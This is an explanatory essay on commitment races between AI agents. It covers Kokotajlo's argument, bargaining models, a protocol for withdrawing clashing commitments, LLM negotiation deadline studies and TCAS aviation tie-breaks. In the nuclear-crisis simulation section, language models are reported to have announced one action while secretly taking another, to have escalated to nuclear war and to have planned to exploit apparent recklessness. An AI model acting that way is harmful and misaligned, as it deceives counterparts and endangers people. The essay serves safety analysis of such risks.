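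### Why agents might commit too soon

The argument concerns agents that choose purely by the expected consequences of their actions. Such an agent doesn't care how its options came about. If someone has used a threat to leave it with two bad choices, it simply takes the less bad one. Kokotajlo calls these agents "consequentialists", in a narrower sense than philosophers usually give the word. The argument then has five steps:

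1. Such an agent will threaten another if it expects the victim to give in and not to retaliate.
2. It will also give in to a credible threat, unless it expects this to invite many more threats.
3. So the agent that commits first can largely control what the other one does.
4. Each agent therefore wants to commit early, although both would benefit from learning more first.
5. If both commit without knowing what the other has done, they may lock in demands that clash.

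"First" in step 3 refers to what the agents know about each other, not to when they commit. A commitment made on Monday has no effect on an agent that commits on Tuesday and hears about Monday's commitment on Wednesday.

This can go wrong even if neither agent is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for.

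Suppose systems A and B are dividing 100 hours of computer time. A can use at most 50 hours, and B can use all 100. The Nash solution gives each of them 50 hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 33.3 and B 66.7, so that each gets two-thirds of its maximum. If A has committed to the first solution and B to the second, A insists on 50 hours and B on 66.7. Each treats the other's demand as bullying, and they fight, perhaps years after they made the commitments.

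### Would sensible agents race?

Kokotajlo argues that an intelligent agent would weigh this danger but may still bind itself before it is wise enough to choose well, because the pressure to commit is there from the start, when the agent knows least.

Another objection is that people rarely end up in costly fights of this kind. Kokotajlo points out that people can't bind themselves for life at will, whereas an AI system might do so by changing its code. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against and care less about their reputations. A third objection is that a system persuaded by "commit now, before it's too late" would also accept many other bad arguments, and so be too incompetent to do harm. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't rely on it.

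Agents can do better by refusing to reward early commitment. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and one irrevocably demands $6. If the other thinks $5 is fair, it can accept with a probability slightly below five in six. The demanding agent then averages just under $5, so it gains nothing by moving first. For any larger demand d, the acceptance probability should be just below 5/d. About one deal in six fails when the demand is $6, but that is far better than certain conflict.

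The rule deters only agents that would respond to it. An agent that has already locked in its demand can't respond, and one with a different idea of fairness won't think it has anything to change. In the computer-time example, A would refuse B's 66.7 hours a quarter of the time, and B would consider this unfair. Still, an agent that expects to meet stubborn opponents has less reason to race, as in the game of chicken.

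*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued more optimistically that an advanced AI could resist being influenced by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The narrower claim that survives is that if both sides race and their demands overlap only slightly, the proposed method would keep the overlap from causing a disaster.

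Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, and the argument is weakest at its starting point. Systems trained on human writing may pick up ideas about fairness that make them poor targets for threats. But people also often give in to threats, so this isn't a dependable safeguard.

### Committing before the news arrives

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes in more detail what agents can do before they bargain. Here too, each agent ends up with a bargaining program that can respond to the other's. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually give in, and otherwise insist on at least half. Bargaining starts at a time T, when each agent knows exactly which program the other has committed to.

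Before T, an agent can commit to limits on the program it will use, open or close the channels through which it learns about the other agent's commitments, or prepare, for instance by thinking more. A commitment may take time to reach the other agent and be verified, and that agent could make a conflicting commitment in the meantime.

Suppose the bakery and the carrier each pick a random moment in a ten-hour day to lock in a price limit, and each does so unless it has already verified that the other has. If verification takes two hours, there is a 36% chance that both commit. If it takes ten minutes, the chance is about 3%. But if the agents race to commit first, their timing is no longer random. If both commit within the first ten minutes, a ten-minute delay guarantees a clash, so faster verification helps only if it takes less time than the gap between their commitments.

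An agent can use a partial commitment to reassure or constrain the other side without settling everything. DiGiovanni's examples include handing later decisions to a successor that has a surrogate goal, or writing strong norms of impartiality into a published specification of how a model should behave. The agent can then put off choosing a single program until it knows more. This helps only if the early commitment leaves room for a fallback, as a promise to renegotiate after a clash does.

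A stranger tactic is to refuse to read the other agent's messages. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she is committed to it. In the meantime, Bob might lock in a high demand, hoping that she will learn of it and give way. He has less reason to do this if Alice makes it clear that she won't read any messages about his commitments until she is ready. But Bob may do the same, and then both would commit without knowing what the other has committed to, which verification was supposed to prevent.

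DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully credible, that neither side has private information and that only two agents interact, which leaves out reputation. But the model doesn't require the agents to have accurate beliefs about each other or to reach a stable outcome. That seems right for a race, where the agents get into trouble because each guesses wrong about what the other has done.

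### Giving the steering wheel time to come back

A protocol called Boomerang deals with commitments that cross in transit. It requires agents to commit through a shared system, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, that can establish when each commitment was published. Each commitment is tentative for a fixed period, during which the agent can withdraw it. Agents can't shorten this period, because if they could, they would race to end it.

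Before the period ends, each agent sends the system its final decision in hidden form, as a hash like the ones used in token swaps. The agent adds random text to the decision before hashing it, so that nobody can work out the decision by hashing the likely answers. It reveals the decision only after the period ends.

The decision has to stay hidden because an agent that could prove early that it wouldn't back down would have made an irrevocable commitment. Boomerang therefore lets anyone who learns the decision too soon cancel the commitment. If Alice proves to Bob too early that she has decided to stand firm, he can use that proof to cancel her commitment.

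Under a further rule, an agent can make its final decision depend on another agent's only if its own tentative period ends later. So only the second agent to commit can say "I'll back down if you don't."

Take a version of chicken in which a crash costs each driver 100, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 10, and a driver who swerves alone loses 20 by ruining the car's paint. The tentative period is one minute, and the cars will meet after three:

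| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | Alice commits to going straight. Her commitment becomes final at 1:01 |
| 0:02 | Bob hasn't yet seen this and commits to going straight too, final at 1:02 |
| 0:53 | Bob sends a hidden decision: "If Alice doesn't take hers back, I take mine back" |
| 0:55 | Alice sends a hidden decision not to take hers back |
| 1:04 | Bob reveals his decision |
| 1:07 | Alice reveals hers. The system makes her commitment binding and cancels Bob's |

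Bob swerves and loses 20, and Alice gains 10. Without the protocol, they would each have lost 100. Bob could still have gone straight, hoping Alice would back down. But Alice knows he has a safe way out, so she has good reason to stand firm, and he has good reason to take the way out.

The result is safe but not especially good, because it rests on choices both drivers made within two seconds. A fourth rule lets them improve on it. At 0:37, Bob offers a new commitment: both cars stop, and he declares Alice the winner and pays her 1. He would lose 1 instead of 20, and she would gain 11 instead of 10. Alice will give up her strong position only if she can be sure Bob will follow through, but his offer becomes final at 1:37, well after her decision does. The fourth rule lets Bob allow her decision to depend on his later one. She accepts, he follows through, and both cars stop.

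Alice may also refuse Bob's offer and wait for a better one. If she does this too close to the deadline, Bob may not have time to make another. The protocol would need a cut-off for new offers and a short waiting time before anyone can reject them. It would also have to handle commitments that depend on each other in a circle.

In the flour deal, Boomerang would save the $120 that the bakery and the carrier lose when both are firm. If the bakery published its $260 ceiling a minute before the carrier published its $340 floor, the carrier would drop the floor and take $260. The bakery would keep most of the gain only because it published first. The two still race under this protocol, but only once, at the start, and losing costs much less.

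### Ways around the tentative period

Within the protocol, Alice has little reason to back down at Bob's request unless he offers her something better. He can't make her back down, and he will still be able to take back his own commitment after hers is final. Critics' objection that she would prefer a real commitment to one that Bob can talk her out of therefore seems misplaced.

The tentative period is useful because Bob didn't know about Alice's commitment when he made his own. If he had known, it would be correct to object that he could always have swerved, so a right to take back his commitment adds nothing.

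More seriously, Alice may not use the protocol at all. If she can bind herself irrevocably elsewhere and prove it to Bob in time, she has no reason to accept a waiting period. Boomerang works only if committing through the shared system is easier or more convincing than the alternatives, which probably requires that nearly everyone already uses it. Participants could punish outside commitments, but whoever punishes loses something by doing so, and each would rather leave it to the others.

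Proxies are another way around it. Alice could announce her decision publicly and pay a trusted intermediary to add the random text, create the hash and send it in her name. The intermediary never reveals the random text, so nobody can cancel the commitment by proving that they know her decision. But if the intermediary has a good record, everybody will believe Alice's announcement. This defeats the purpose of hiding the decision, and the proposal offers no solution.

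An agent that plays many such games may also go straight even when it was second, to gain a reputation for ruthlessness. Making everyone anonymous would prevent this, but it would also erase good reputations. Erasing only the identities of ruthless agents wouldn't work either, because a new identity would then be a sign of ruthlessness.

The protocol suits agents that have made conflicting demands by accident and would like to be able to withdraw them. It does much less against an agent that wants to be locked into its demand. A marketplace could still adopt the protocol for price limits and similar demands, since agents there mostly want deals. It could also refuse to enforce any demand that hadn't been through the waiting period.

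### Language models that lose track of the clock

A tentative period helps an agent only if the agent notices that it is ending. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested whether language models adjust to a deadline measured in seconds. Pairs of agents, playing a hiring manager and a job candidate, had to settle seven terms such as salary, holidays and starting date. Each side had its own private scores and an outside option worth 4,500 points. Each message used up the time it would take to speak at 150 words a minute.

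Some pairs heard the total time limit once, at the start. Others also saw the number of seconds left on every turn. The main model was GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 built for conversation, and each figure here comes from 100 negotiations:

| Time limit | Deals when told the limit once | Deals when shown the time left |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
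| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |

Overall, the agents closed 4% of deals in the first condition and 32% in the second. Their offers were about equally generous in both. More deals closed in the second because agents who could see the clock had more than six times the odds of accepting an offer of the same value.

When the limit was five to nine messages instead of a length of time, pairs of agents using the same model reached agreement in 98% to 100% of negotiations. In the timed version, a typical message ran to about 93 words, so five of them would take around three minutes to speak, which is less than even the shortest limit. The agents could have finished in time, but didn't pace themselves.

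It isn't clear that the agents failed because they couldn't estimate the time. Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with a reminder on every turn that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency. The agents closed even more deals than with the countdown, although the reminder didn't include how much time was left. Perhaps the models can act appropriately near a deadline but need a prompt to do so.

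Follow-up tests in May 2026 tried two other kinds of help. One repeated the original limit on every turn, and the other instructed the agents to work out the elapsed and remaining time before acting. Results varied between testing periods, so each row has its own comparison figures:

| Model | Help given | Told the limit once | With this help | Shown the time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Limit repeated | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
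| GPT-4.1 | Told to track time | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Limit repeated | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Told to track time | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Limit repeated | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to track time | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

Telling models to track the time worked better than a countdown for one model but made another, GPT-5-mini, close fewer deals. With the charge for speaking time removed, GPT-5-mini closed at least 95% of deals when told the limit once, but only 21% to 60% when told to track the time.

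Five of the ten model configurations reached clearly more deals when shown the time left. GPT-4.1, an older model that doesn't reason at length before answering, did best, with its deal rate rising from 45% to 72%. Standard GPT-5.1 rose only from 0.3% to 2.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never got above 4%. Some configurations, including GPT-5, spent so long reasoning that they ran out of time after two or three messages. They barely had a chance to negotiate, so their results are weak evidence about whether such models can track time. In a second, harder scenario, almost no pairs reached a deal, whether or not they were shown the time left.

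The study did not compare the models with humans, and its newest models date from late 2025, so today's leading models may track time better. The remedy is simple enough to use anyway. The software that runs an agent should show it the time left, and should itself carry out anything that must happen by a deadline.

### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

An agent in a conflict can become more dangerous when it knows that time is nearly up. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war on a scale that reached 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions, not the numbers.

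The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns, nine without an explicit deadline and twelve with one. GPT-5.2 changed most between the two kinds of game. The median of its highest action in each game was 175 without a deadline, which corresponds to nuclear posturing, and 900 with one, which is beyond threatening a strategic nuclear strike. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Claude's median was about 850 in both kinds of game, but it won all six games without a deadline and two of the six with one.

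Half of the games with deadlines ended within two turns of the limit. In one of them, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. An opponent's past restraint is poor evidence of what it will do on the last turn, when there is no next turn for retaliation.

Eight of the available actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. Models de-escalated only by reducing violence. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up 7% of choices.

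Accidents added to the danger. The simulation had a small chance of replacing a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side that took the action knew this was unintended. Such accidents happened in 86% of games. Two of them turned GPT-5.2's chosen actions, at 725 and 950, into all-out nuclear war. Some of Payne's footnotes record these as GPT-5.2's own choices, but the main account attributes both to accidents. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. All three cases were in games with deadlines.

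A side that escalated by accident could not prove it, and some models planned to exploit the confusion by letting their opponent think they were reckless. This is a problem for any agreement that lets an agent undo a mistake, and it is another reason to have a neutral party keep the records.

The effect of the deadlines is uncertain because the scenarios with time limits also differed in subject from those without. The scenarios about a standoff, scarce resources, regime survival and fear of a first strike had time limits, while those about alliances and shifts in power didn't. A model might fight harder because its regime is at stake, with or without a deadline. The rules also awarded territory to whichever side escalated further in a turn, so conceding was usually a bad move. Finally, 21 games between models that have since been replaced are too few to establish how such systems generally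 behave.

These deadlines were counted in turns, a kind of limit the hiring agents handled well. A visible last turn helps two sides that both want a deal, but it also lets a losing side strike when the other can no longer respond, so it would be risky to conclude that every negotiation should have one. Where the agents can hurt each other, an agreement could automatically extend the talks after any late escalation, so that no agent can get the last move by waiting for it.

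### Two machines that choose opposite directions

Preventing a collision between two planes is a version of this problem that has to be solved in less than a minute. One plane should climb and the other descend, and it matters much less which does which. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) settles this between the planes' computers without help from the ground.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigation bureau BFU, describes how the airborne collision avoidance system TCAS works. Each aircraft's computer tracks nearby aircraft by their transponder signals and recalculates the time to closest approach every second. At cruising altitudes, it warns the pilots when 48 seconds remain. At 35 seconds, it gives them an instruction, which they must carry out themselves. The two computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the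 other "descend".

The computers on two aircraft might choose the same direction at the same moment, so the system breaks ties using each aircraft's permanent identification number, its Mode S address. The aircraft with the lower number takes priority, and the other has to reverse its choice. Neither aircraft can gain priority by acting faster.

Early versions of TCAS didn't let two aircraft change direction once they had agreed on one. Chludzinski (2009) explains in *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* that the designers had wrongly assumed pilots would always follow the advice. Version 7 therefore allowed reversals. If one plane descends when it should climb, the system can tell the other to climb instead.

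But the tie-break could prevent a reversal. Suppose the plane with the lower number ignores an instruction to climb and descends, while the other plane descends as instructed. The second plane's computer might calculate that it should reverse its instruction, but the rule can prevent this because the plane with the lower number has priority. A European monitoring project reported this weakness in the reversal logic in April 2000.

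Two events then showed how dangerous this was. On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines planes, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 carrying 677 people in total, nearly collided over Japan. According to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, both had received proper TCAS instructions. On 1 July 2002, in almost identical circumstances, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on both planes.

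At Überlingen, an air traffic controller working alone at two workstations noticed the conflict too late and told the Tupolev to descend. TCAS told its crew to climb, but they kept following the controller. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS:

| Time (UTC) | On the Boeing |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS says "descend", and the crew begins to do so |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS says "increase descent" |
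| 21:35:19 | The crew reports the descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 21:35:32 | The planes collide at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing crew had 36 seconds between the first instruction and the collision. They spent that time descending, as instructed, but the instruction relied on the other plane climbing, and it was descending too. Reversing the instruction might have saved both aircraft. A critic in FlightGlobal found it hard to imagine a more appropriate moment for a reversal, but noted BFU's finding that the technical conditions for one weren't met. BFU also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory rules on how TCAS fitted in with the rest of air traffic control.

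EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004), from the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, listed both events among several late reversals. It estimated that an aircraft would meet this problem, with the other plane manoeuvring against its instructions, about once every 213,000 flight hours over Europe, which is not rare given how many aircraft fly there.

### Reversing in time

Version 7.1 of TCAS lets each plane's computer check whether its own pilot is complying. If the plane with the lower number, which still has priority, is descending when it should climb, its computer can now change its instruction from climb to descend. The other plane's computer must then reverse its instruction too, telling its crew to climb.

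Chludzinski evaluated this and a second change for the US aviation authority, using about 8.4 million simulated encounters timed to be as difficult as possible. A near collision here means that the planes pass with less than 100 feet of vertical separation. Compared with Version 7, the results were:

| Encounter | Near collisions prevented | New near collisions |
|---|---|---|
| One pilot ignores the instructions | 648 | 40 |
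| Only one plane has TCAS | 223 | 18 |
| Both pilots follow the instructions | 0 | 23 |

The last row shows the safeguard's drawback. When everybody complies, a reversal is rarely needed, and the new logic sometimes ordered one by mistake. Most of these cases involved planes climbing or descending at about 5,000 feet a minute. Such a plane takes a while to change direction, so for a time it looks as though its pilot is disobeying. Chludzinski considered the added risk small because the combination of speeds and equipment is uncommon. The counts compare the two versions in hard cases and don't estimate how often planes would nearly collide in practice.

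The designers also wanted to prevent reversals less than ten seconds before the planes meet, which is too late to do any good. They dropped that part because it made outcomes worse in simulations where both pilots complied. An exit can look like a pure improvement and still do harm in cases its designers didn't consider.

The second change in version 7.1 replaced the instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". Some pilots had responded to the old wording by climbing or descending faster, when it always meant to do so more slowly. The change still solved 60 encounters and spoiled 17 in the simulations, where pilots never misunderstood an instruction.

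Agents that make deals could use a similar tie-break, with the marketplace drawing a random number for each clash after both sides have stated their demands. A fixed number works for planes because neither crew minds whether it climbs or descends, but in a dispute over price, the agent with the lowest number would win every time. With a random draw, each driver in the car game with the damaged paint would lose 5 on average, instead of 100 in a crash, and neither would gain by being quick.

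They also need a rule for owners who step in late, because the worst combination, as at Überlingen, is when one side follows the agreement and the other has stopped following it without saying so. Suppose the agents of two trucks approaching a bakery's only loading dock agree that one will wait. If the owner of the waiting truck then tells its driver to go ahead, that truck's agent should immediately change its signal to "entering" so that the other truck stops.
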